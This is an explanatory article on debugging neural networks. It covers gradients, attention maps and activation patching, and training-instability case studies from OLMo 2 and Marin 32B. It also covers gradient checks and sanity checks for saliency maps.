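# Debugging neural networks with gradients, activation patching and attention maps

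## What gradients, attention maps and activation patching measure

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Programmers write these steps, but a training algorithm sets the numbers used in them, called weights, by adjusting them gradually until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. A big network has billions of weights, so engineers can rarely find the cause of an error, such as a misread scan or a wrongly completed sentence, by reading the source code. They can still take measurements, because they can inspect and change every intermediate number in the computation. Gradients, attention maps and activation patching are common methods of measurement.

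Gradients, attention maps and activation patching measure different quantities, and they can give completely different results on the same network and input. People often treat them as competing ways to produce the same ranking of what mattered to the output.

### The forward and the backward pass

A network processes an input layer by layer to produce an output. This computation is called the forward pass, and every number or vector computed along the way is an activation. A common non-linear step is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). During training, a loss function compares the output with the desired answer and returns a single number, the loss, which grows as the output gets worse.

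A gradient is the rate at which the output or the loss changes when something earlier in the computation changes very slightly. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, a handout for a Stanford course, works through the function f = (x + y) · z, with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The forward pass gives q = x + y = 3 and then f = q · z = −12. The backward pass starts from f. Because f is the product of q and z, it changes by z for every unit of change in q, and by q for every unit of change in z. The gradient for q is therefore −4, and the gradient for z is 3. Changing x or y changes q by the same amount, so the gradients for x and y are also −4. For example, raising x by 0.01 changes f from −12 to −12.04.

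Backpropagation applies the same rule at every step of a network of any size, multiplying the gradient that arrives from the output side by the operation's local rate of change. For a ReLU, that rate is 1 where the input was positive and 0 elsewhere, so a ReLU with a negative input passes no gradient back.

This procedure is backpropagation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Baydin et al., 2015) explains that a single backward pass computes the gradient for every input and every weight, typically with two to three times the arithmetic of the function itself. Propagating derivatives forward instead would take one pass for each input or weight. Backpropagation uses more memory, though, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

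Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. For debugging, an engineer can use the same method to compute other gradients. For example, the gradient of the score for "dog" with respect to each pixel of a photograph can be drawn as a heat map, which is the basic form of saliency map. Gradients with respect to activations inside the network take no more computation.

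### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest in a way that suits debugging. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities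 are positive and sum to 1.

A standard layer has two parts. One is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The other is a set of attention heads, and only these move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, they enter the formula that Vaswani and colleagues gave:

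Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The head takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at every position, which gives one score per position. It divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of dimensions in a key vector, because very large scores would make the softmax's gradients almost vanish. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. In models that predict the next token, a mask forces the weights of all later positions to zero. The head uses the weights to compute a weighted average of the value vectors. Another matrix maps this average back into the residual stream, where the outputs of all heads are added together.

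A head's attention weights depend on queries and keys, while the content it moves comes from the values. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head takes information from is separable from what information it carries over. An attention map shows only the weights.

People still read attention maps as pictures of influence, which is natural and sometimes right, but the attention formula does not support it. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might, as a side benefit, make models easier to interpret. The slides for Katanforoosh's Stanford lecture *What's Going On Inside My Model?* present attention as a relevance heat map in which "darker = more influence".

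### A tiny change, a share, a replacement

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one number changed by a tiny amount and everything else stayed fixed. The result is exact for tiny changes but may be wrong for large ones. An attention weight measures the share one position had in one head's average.

Activation patching is an experiment that changes a network's activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure using the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one. The experimenter measures how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" shift, and repeats the process for every component of interest. Patching activations from a corrupted run into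 a clean run is called noising, and the reverse is called denoising.

The older technique of ablation sets an activation to zero instead. This is less precise than activation patching, because an activation in the Colosseum run may also encode that the text is English and that the sentence states a fact about a place, and zeroing it removes all of that information at once. In activation patching, the experimenter controls what varies by choosing the second prompt. For example, patching in an activation saved from an Italian version of the sentence would help locate the parts of the model that represent the language, since the landmark stays the same.

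The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find components that process the person's identity, but it will miss any that represent the fact that the answer must be a country, because that requirement is the same in both runs.

### One head, two tokens

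A toy network small enough to compute by hand shows how far apart the results can lie. It has one attention head and two tokens, A and B, and each value is a single number instead of a vector. Token A has attention weight 0.9 and value 0. Token B has attention weight 0.1 and value 20. The head's output is

o = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 20 = 2

and the network turns this into a score

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − o) = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.

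The score rises along with o until o reaches 1 and is flat from there on. Engineers call such a score saturated.

An attention map of this head would show a dark square on A and a pale one on B. But A contributes 0.9 · 0 = 0 to the output, so the output of 2 comes entirely from B.

The gradient doesn't show what produced the score here either. Because 1 − o is negative, the ReLU passes no gradient back, so the gradient of y is 0 with respect to o, both values and both weights. This is correct, since changing any of them slightly leaves y at exactly 1. The scoring function comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, in which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used it to argue that plain gradients fail a minimal requirement, that a feature should get a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the path from a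 reference input to the actual one.

For activation patching, suppose token B has value 0 in a corrupted input and everything else is the same. Patching that 0 into the clean run lowers o to 0, so y = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. The score drops from 1 to 0, so B is the cause.

Patching can miss a cause, depending on the replacement value. If B's corrupted value had been 12, the head would output 1.2, the score would stay at 1, and B would look irrelevant. Any replacement value of 10 or more gives the same result. Redundancy can also hide a cause. If we add a third token C with the same weight and value as B, and lower A's weight to 0.8, then o = 4. Patching only B or only C to 0 leaves o = 2 and y = 1, so neither appears to matter. The score falls only when both are patched at once.

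Gradients can also mislead when the score isn't saturated. Suppose B has a value of 5 in the two-token version, so that o = 0.5 and the score is no longer flat. The gradient is then 0.9 for A's value and 0.1 for B's, because a small change in a value is multiplied by the token's attention weight. Both gradients are correct for small changes, but a reader who read them as contributions to the score would still pick A, which contributed nothing.

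Real models contain both of these tokens. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) found token A in BERT, a language model, by measuring the length of each value vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it. The separator token that marks the end of a passage got very large attention weights, but its vectors were short where its weights were high (rank correlation −0.69), so it added little. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) found token B in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, where tokens with little attention can have very long value vectors. In its illustration, which uses the same numbers, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, twice what a vector of length 1 would contribute with all of the attention.

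How often this matters is less clear. For ordinary words in BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no relation between weight and vector length, and in an average head the lengths varied by only about 22 per cent around their mean. The toy example is therefore extreme for most words, but representative for separators and punctuation. In either case, multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed vector before drawing the map corrects the problem with little extra computation.

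### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the toy network classifies film reviews, A is the word "dreadful" and B is a full stop. The attention map would look sensible but would be wrong about what drove the score. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that an explanation can also be faithful but implausible, because a network may solve a problem by a method that no person would think of.

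Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human evaluators can't establish that an explanation is faithful, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't establish it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who reads it next to a prediction of reoffending.

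A test of faithfulness has to involve running the model. Erasure, for example, removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Few methods would pass every such test on every input, so Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness graded by model, task and type of input instead of judged as a yes or no. Faithfulness and plausibility may well be correlated in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation, on a small sample, for explanations that language models write of their own answers. It used a patching-based score for faithfulness and GPT-4o as the judge of plausibility. Even with such a correlation, a plausible explanation of a particular wrong output may still be unfaithful.

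In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that a gradient-based score is not a causal effect of the feature without extra assumptions about how the data arose. An attribution map that is faithful to a loan model may show that the postcode raised an applicant's score, but an applicant who moved house would not necessarily get the same rise, since income and other inputs might change along with the address.

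### Code, data or learned behaviour

Before choosing a tool, it helps to identify the likely kind of fault, because different kinds need very different repairs. The training code may contain a sign error or set the learning rate so high that the weights change erratically. The data may contain wrong labels or a shortcut, which is a cue that happens to predict the label in the training set but is unrelated to the task. Or the code may run as intended and inspection may find no problems in the data, but the trained network has still learned a procedure that fails on some inputs.

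*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) classifies defects by where they are found. Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or labels, model contamination is a defect in the weights, and test-time contamination is a defect in the input when the model is in use, such as an image preprocessed differently from the training images. Repair also depends on how the defect arose. Activation patching may trace a wrong answer to a single attention head without revealing whether mislabelled examples or a bug in the code shaped that head, so the engineer has to check both separately.

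Symptoms are seldom enough to identify the cause of a problem. Katanforoosh opens his lecture with a language model of 200 billion weights whose newest checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, has passed its sanity checks. But it does worse on some reasoning benchmarks, gives in more often to prompts designed to get around its safety training, and slows down the software agents that run on it. The cause could be a change in the mix of training data, an unstable stretch of training, or something in the model's internals. His slides sort the evidence to collect into training records, internals, data and behaviour on tests. The training records are the easiest place to start because logs of the loss and the gradient norm already exist by the time anyone notices a problem.

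## Gradient norms and a training run that kept spiking

A log of gradient norms is useful only if the gradients are correct. Engineers can check them before a long run begins, using tests with a definite right answer.

### Tests with a known answer

A finite-difference check compares the result of backpropagation with the definition of a derivative. The engineer moves one input up and down by a small step h, runs the forward pass both times, and divides the difference between the outputs by 2h. For f(x) = x³ at x = 2, the exact derivative is 3x² = 12. With h = 0.001, the check gives

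(2.001³ − 1.999³) / 0.002 = (8.012006001 − 7.988005999) / 0.002 = 12.000001.

If someone had coded the derivative of x³ as 3x by mistake, backpropagation would return 6 and the error would be obvious.

The discrepancy of 0.000001 comes from the step size h and shrinks with the square of h. But when h is very small, the two outputs are almost equal and rounding errors dominate their difference, so the error grows again. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) plots this error as a U-shaped curve.

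The method is also slow, since every input needs its own pair of forward passes. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) therefore recommends it mainly for testing gradient code, not for training. *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes a faster version in PyTorch, a popular library for building networks. This version moves all inputs at once in a random direction and compares a single numerical estimate with the gradient code's result. If the two differ, the engineer can run the slow version to find which derivative is wrong.

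Passing this check means the backward pass matches the forward pass, but the forward pass may still compute the wrong thing. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy warns that such mistakes rarely cause an error message. Usually the network trains anyway but performs a bit worse.

One bug he describes mixes data between the examples in a batch, the group of training examples that a network processes together. Suppose a batch holds the examples (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) as two rows, and the next operation needs each example in a column. Transposing the array gives the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), which is correct. Reshaping it instead gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), so the first column holds 1, 3 and 5, which come from both examples. The program still runs because the array has the right shape, and the network can learn to ignore the numbers from other examples.

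Karpathy's test replaces the loss with something trivial, such as the sum of all outputs for example 1, and runs the backward pass down to the inputs. Only example 1 should get a non-zero gradient. If any other example gets one, information has leaked between examples. The same test can show whether a language model has access to the token it is supposed to predict.

A zero gradient is weaker evidence, because a ReLU with a negative input also blocks the gradient, so it makes sense to repeat the test on several inputs. Batch normalisation mixes examples by design, because it rescales activations using averages over the batch, so the engineer has to switch that averaging off before running the test.

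### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Correct gradients can still be useless for training if they are far too small or too large. If each of 100 layers multiplies the gradient by 0.9 during the backward pass, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 of it reaches the first layer, which then hardly learns. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, the gradient grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000, and a single update can ruin the weights. Engineers call these vanishing and exploding gradients.

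In a real network, each layer's factor is a matrix. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu et al., 2012) analyses networks that apply the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which repeated multiplication stretches a vector. Gradients can explode only if this eigenvalue exceeds 1/γ, where γ is the steepest slope of the non-linear step. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, γ is 1/4, so the eigenvalue has to exceed 4.

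Engineers keep the factors near 1 by choosing suitable starting weights and by adding normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. They also clip gradients. If the limit is 1 and a gradient has norm 5, the training code divides the gradient by 5, which keeps its direction but shortens the step.

### How the OLMo 2 team removed its spikes

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI debugged the training of its open language models. An earlier model, OLMo-0424, performed about as well as its budget would suggest, but its loss occasionally spiked. Its gradient norm spiked more often, and large spikes in the norm often came before spikes in the loss. The norm also grew slowly over the run, and the spikes became more frequent as it grew. Since larger models spiked more, the team feared that a bigger run would diverge,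 meaning that the loss would rise and not recover.

To compare runs, the team defined a spike score as the percentage of logged values that lie at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000 values. A score of 0.40 for the gradient norm means that about 4 steps in 1,000 were spikes.

The team used the log to find the step at which each spike happened, then looked up the batch that the model was processing. Many of these batches contained long repetitions of the same n-gram, a short run of tokens. But the same text could cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or stop causing one after the team reshuffled the data. It also appeared in batches without spikes.

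The team therefore tested the link by comparing two runs, one of which left such sequences out of the loss. Leaving them out removed many, but not all, of the gradient spikes and did not affect the slow growth of the norm. For OLMo 2, the team deleted every document in which a span of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row.

OLMo-0424 initialised later layers with smaller weights. In a model of width 4,096, the matrices that write to the residual stream would start with a standard deviation of about 0.011 in layer 1 and 0.002 in layer 32. OLMo 2 initialises all weights with a standard deviation of 0.02.

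To test the new initialisation, the team first made a baseline that spiked quickly, mainly by shortening the warmup, the opening phase when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) rises from zero. With the new initialisation, the gradient's spike score fell from 0.40 to 0.03 and the loss spikes disappeared. The model learned slightly more slowly, but the team made up for this with other settings.

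The team also ran 50 documents through untrained models and computed a growth exponent for each model. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the vector length at the last layer to that at the first, divided by the number of layers. An exponent of 0 corresponds to a factor of 1 per layer, and 0.095 to the factor of 1.1 in the example above. The new initialisation gave exponents closer to 0 for both activations and gradients.

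**Normalisation.** OLMo-0424 normalised the input of each attention and feed-forward block. OLMo 2 normalises the output instead, before adding it to the residual stream. It also uses QK-norm, which normalises the queries and keys inside each attention head so that their dot products can't become extremely large. Neither change worked well alone, but together they lowered the spike score from 0.108 to 0.069. The team also switched to RMSNorm, a more common type of normalisation, and found no difference.

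**AdamW's epsilon.** The optimiser, AdamW, turns gradients into weight updates. It divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size plus a small constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. The team lowered ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁶, the old value shrinks its update to 9 per cent of what it would be without ε, and the new value shrinks it only to 99 per cent. In a comparison, the gradient norm settled sooner and stayed lower with the smaller ε, and the loss fell faster.

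**Weight decay on embeddings.** Weight decay keeps weights from growing too large by multiplying each one by slightly less than 1 at every step. In OLMo-0424 it also shrank the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token. Halving a vector's length doesn't change the output of a normalisation layer, but it doubles the effect of adding a change of a given size to the vector, so the vector's gradient doubles too. As the embeddings shrink, gradients in the early layers should therefore grow.

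In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) had found signs of this by running 500 documents through checkpoints of a related model. Activations shrank as training went on, especially in early layers. That evidence came from a single run in which many other things changed too. Walsh and colleagues then compared runs with and without decay on the embeddings. With decay, the embeddings shrank, the gradient norm rose and the spike score was 0.16, compared with 0.092 without it.

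The spike scores come from experiments with different baselines, so they don't show which change helped most. Comparing the complete runs gives weaker evidence than the experiments on single changes, because the training data also changed between OLMo-0424 and OLMo 2.

The team also had two implementations of the z-loss, a penalty that keeps the final logits small. Both gave the same value in the forward pass, but their gradients differed in the backward pass, probably because of numerical precision, and the training curves drifted apart. Neither the model's ordinary loss nor its test results got worse, but the team went back to where the curves had split and retrained from there.

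### Marin 32B and the fixes that failed

The OLMo team could study an earlier model's spikes before training the next one. Marin, an open project that documents its training runs publicly, had to debug a model with 32 billion weights in the middle of training in 2025. The loss spiked more than it had for Marin's smaller model, but at first it recovered quickly each time, and several outside experts thought the spikes were acceptable. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the start of persistent spikes to around step 70,000. According to Marin's report from the time, the loss spiked at about step 80,000 and didn't return to its old level.

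The engineers tried these remedies:

| Training step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Lower the clipping limit for the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Clip weight updates more than two standard deviations above their recent average | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Before 80,000 | Skip such updates entirely | Spikes continued |
| Restart from 80,000 | Rebuild the optimiser's stored averages | Stable for a few thousand steps, then new spikes |
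| Restart from 80,000 | Replace AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser | Good at first, then the loss spiked and kept rising |
| Restart from 80,000 | Add QK-norm and warm up the learning rate again | Loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes stopped |

The engineers based their early remedies on the logs. The gradient norm was usually about 0.2 and often rose much higher before a loss spike, so they limited it to 0.2. They then noticed that the size of the weight updates jumped even before the gradient norm did, and clipped the updates instead. Neither change stopped the spikes. A signal that helps predict a spike may not cause it, so suppressing the signal may leave the cause in place.

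The Muon trial was not a fair test of the optimiser, because Marin also raised the learning rate and kept a schedule designed for Adam. The engineers thought Muon needed more tuning. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens without any loss spikes.

The evidence for QK-norm is much stronger. With it, the model trained for another 80,000 steps without spikes, while the other restarts from the same checkpoint had failed, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Marin concluded that the problem was in the attention layers. But its 8-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight trial had both been stable without QK-norm, so leaving it out can't be the whole cause.

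Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted again, but the loss on held-out text stayed the same, which suggested that the cause was the data rather than the model. Marin's shuffling method had put related documents close together, so the model was suddenly training on a different kind of text. The engineers restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and a new set of mathematical texts, and the shift didn't recur.

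### When bad data causes divergence

Engineers at OLMo and Marin had to infer the cause from a failure. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) introduced the cause themselves by adding random tokens to clean text. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, repeating each set-up with 20 random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

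Many runs diverged when the training data contained noise. In a model of 540 million weights, no run diverged when 30 per cent of tokens were noise, but every run did at 70 per cent. Noise drawn from only five different tokens was much worse than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, and it hardly mattered whether those five were common or rare. This fits the OLMo team's suspicion that repetitive text causes spikes, although Zhang and colleagues studied lasting divergence and counted brief spikes as stable. Deeper models were also more likely to diverge. A 35-layer model did so in 15 per cent of runs with only 5 per cent noise.

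Whether a run diverged depended partly on chance. Of four runs shown with the same model and the same share of noise, two diverged and two didn't. The OLMo team found that the same text caused a spike in one run but not in another, as one would expect if bad data makes instability more likely, not certain.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to tell bad data from an excessive learning rate, which can also make a run diverge. They recorded the largest attention logit, the score that a head computes before the softmax, at step 1,000. With clean data and high learning rates, training became unstable once this value passed about 4,000. With noisy data, it became unstable at about 1,800, and the value never reached 4,000. If a run diverges with a value between these two thresholds, the cause is therefore probably the data. The thresholds held for several model sizes, but they depend on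 the step at which the logit is measured, so engineers can't simply copy them to another run. Earlier research, which measured at step 2,000, had put the learning-rate threshold at 10,000.

QK-norm prevented every divergence in these experiments, even with 70 per cent noise. The researchers had caused the divergences by corrupting the data, yet a change to the attention layers prevented them. This complicates Marin's diagnosis, because QK-norm could have worked there even if the data triggered the spikes. Whether the data is at fault matters when choosing a fix, since noise also worsened the loss on clean text in runs that stayed stable, and clean data gave the best results.

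### Gradients that grow on schedule

A gradient norm can rise without any fault in the data or the architecture. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) describes a language model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, whose gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. The paper traces the rise to the combination of weight decay, normalisation and a falling learning rate.

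Take a layer whose output goes straight into a normalisation layer, and write x for its weights, g for their gradient, γ for the learning rate and λ for the strength of weight decay. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights to

x − γg − γλx.

Making x longer or shorter doesn't change the normalised output, so the gradient has no component along x and is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the new weights is

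(1 − λγ)²‖x‖² + γ²‖g‖².

The first term shows decay shrinking the weights, and the second shows the gradient step lengthening them. When the two effects balance, the length stays constant. Dropping a tiny term in λ²γ² then leaves

‖g‖ / ‖x‖ = √(2λ/γ).

The learning rate is in the denominator, so the ratio rises as the learning rate falls late in training. With λ = 0.0001, the ratio is about 0.045 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.45 at 0.001. Real gradients rise less than this because, at low learning rates, the weights change too slowly to reach each new balance point.

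Defazio's remedy, AdamC, lowers the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the predicted ratio constant. In the language model, it removed most of the late growth in the gradient norm and reduced the loss. He tuned the learning rate separately for the standard and corrected methods, so the gain is unlikely to come from better tuning. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the same correction applied to a simpler optimiser removed the sharp rise at the end but not a slower rise throughout training, which the theory doesn't explain. The derivation also fits transformers only loosely, since many of their layers don't feed directly into a normalisation layer.

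Later work offers some support for this. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that near-constant gradient norms seem to help training. Marin had seen gradients grow late in the training of its smaller model and used AdamC for the final phase of the 32B run.

### From a warning to a cause

A rising gradient norm can come from shrinking embeddings or a falling learning rate, and a spike can follow repetitive text or poor starting weights. The norm combines the gradients of all weights into one number, so it can't distinguish between these causes. It does show that something has changed and at which step, so the engineer knows which batch and checkpoint to examine. Finding the cause takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

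Such experiments can also mislead. If a model diverges in 15 per cent of runs, a useless fix tested in a single run will appear to work 85 per cent of the time. Repeating the test with several seeds solves this for small models but usually takes too much compute for large ones. Restarting from a checkpoint that reliably leads to spikes, as Marin did, is a substitute that takes less compute.

Testing changes only one at a time would also have led the OLMo team to reject both reordered normalisation and QK-norm, which helped only in combination. And a test can be too short. When Walsh and colleagues doubled the learning rate, the loss was lower at first, and the original rate gave a lower loss only after more than 200 billion tokens. After they lowered both learning rates to zero, as at the end of a real run, the difference almost disappeared.

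## Saliency maps that barely change when the network is randomised

The OLMo and Marin teams used gradients to find out why training went wrong. An engineer can also draw gradients as a saliency map to investigate why a trained network gave a particular output. The simplest maps look noisy, so researchers have invented many refinements, some of which produce clean and convincing maps. Two of the methods with the cleanest maps depend very little on what the network has learned.

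### Six ways to turn gradients into a map

Let x be an image and S(x) the network's raw score for one class, such as "dog". The plain gradient gives pixel i the value

∂S/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies this by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, where S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, these products are exactly the terms that add up to the score.

Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline x′, such as a black image, which stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

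(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

SmoothGrad adds random noise g to the image N times and averages the N maps:

(1/N) · Σₙ E(x + gₙ)

Here E can be any of the other methods. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual settings as about 50 noisy copies and noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass, so its result is no longer the gradient of the score. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at any ReLU whose input was negative, and Guided Backpropagation also blocks any gradient that is itself negative. Suppose gradients of 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1 arrive at three ReLUs whose inputs were 1, 2 and −1. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.4, −0.5 and 0, while Guided Backpropagation passes on 0.4, 0 and 0.

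Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record the responses in grids called feature maps. It stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient over each feature map Aᵏ to get a weight wₖ, and computes

ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

These grids are much smaller than the image, so the enlarged map is coarse. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the map from Guided Backpropagation.

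The methods often disagree. In the textbook chapter's example, a network classified a photograph of a dog with a book as a greyhound. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, but Grad-CAM highlights only the book. Nobody knows which map is right, because nobody knows how the network recognised the dog. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

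### A flat score and the choice of baseline

At x = 2, the toy network's score, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is saturated, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. SmoothGrad hardly helps. If inputs range from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, only 0.6 per cent of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the attribution is about 0.006.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 follows the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 while α is below 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 1/2 and the attribution is

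(2 − 0) · 1/2 = 1.

This equals the rise in the score, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the attributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, a property they call completeness. A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at separate points, usually 20 to 300. If the resulting attributions don't add up to the difference in score, the approximation needs more points.

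In this example, the attribution is 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1 or more. Both values are correct relative to their baselines, so an engineer needs to know the baseline to interpret the attribution.

In images, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly 0, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a killer whale whose black parts are unmarked for this reason. The article also describes a hypothetical medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of 0, a patient's blood sugar level of 0 would get no attribution, even though it would be fatal.

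Other baselines miss different pixels. A blurred copy of the image gives more attribution to pixels that differ from their neighbours. A random noise image gives too little to pixels it matches by chance. Averaging over many noise images mostly corrects this, but it requires choosing a type of noise.

Even with the same baseline, attribution methods can divide the credit between inputs differently. For example, suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing costs, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

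Even so, integrated gradients has helped find a real bug. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, which a chemist would expect to matter. When they checked the architecture, they found that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs of atoms, so the network treated these atoms alike.

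### Destroying what the network has learned

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests.

One test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input until no trained weights were left. The maps were recomputed after each step. The test took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and was also run on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A second version randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

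The other test randomises the data. The researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95 per cent of these labels right. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. If its map for a new image matches the map from a network trained on the correct labels, the map can't be showing how images relate to labels.

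The researchers compared maps using four measures. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from most to least important. One version used the signed attributions and the other used their absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, variation and pattern of small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. All four were close to 0 when the researchers compared real maps with random noise.

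The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed markedly. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In one example, a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and a network with random weights produced virtually indistinguishable Guided Backpropagation maps of the same X-ray. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a digit as relevant.

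For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the values. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. With signs included, the correlation dropped to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps therefore did respond to the weights, but they are commonly drawn using absolute values, and a person looking at those would probably miss the change.

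The researchers also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Its output closely resembled the maps from Guided Backpropagation. Erasing everything but the edges from a photograph also made little visible difference to those maps.

### Why the outline survives

Multiplying the gradient by the input puts the image into the map. The background of a handwritten digit is 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is. For example, a row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 with gradients 0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.6, 0.9 gives the products 0, 0, 0.5, −0.6, 0. The pen stroke stands out in the absolute values even though the gradients are random.

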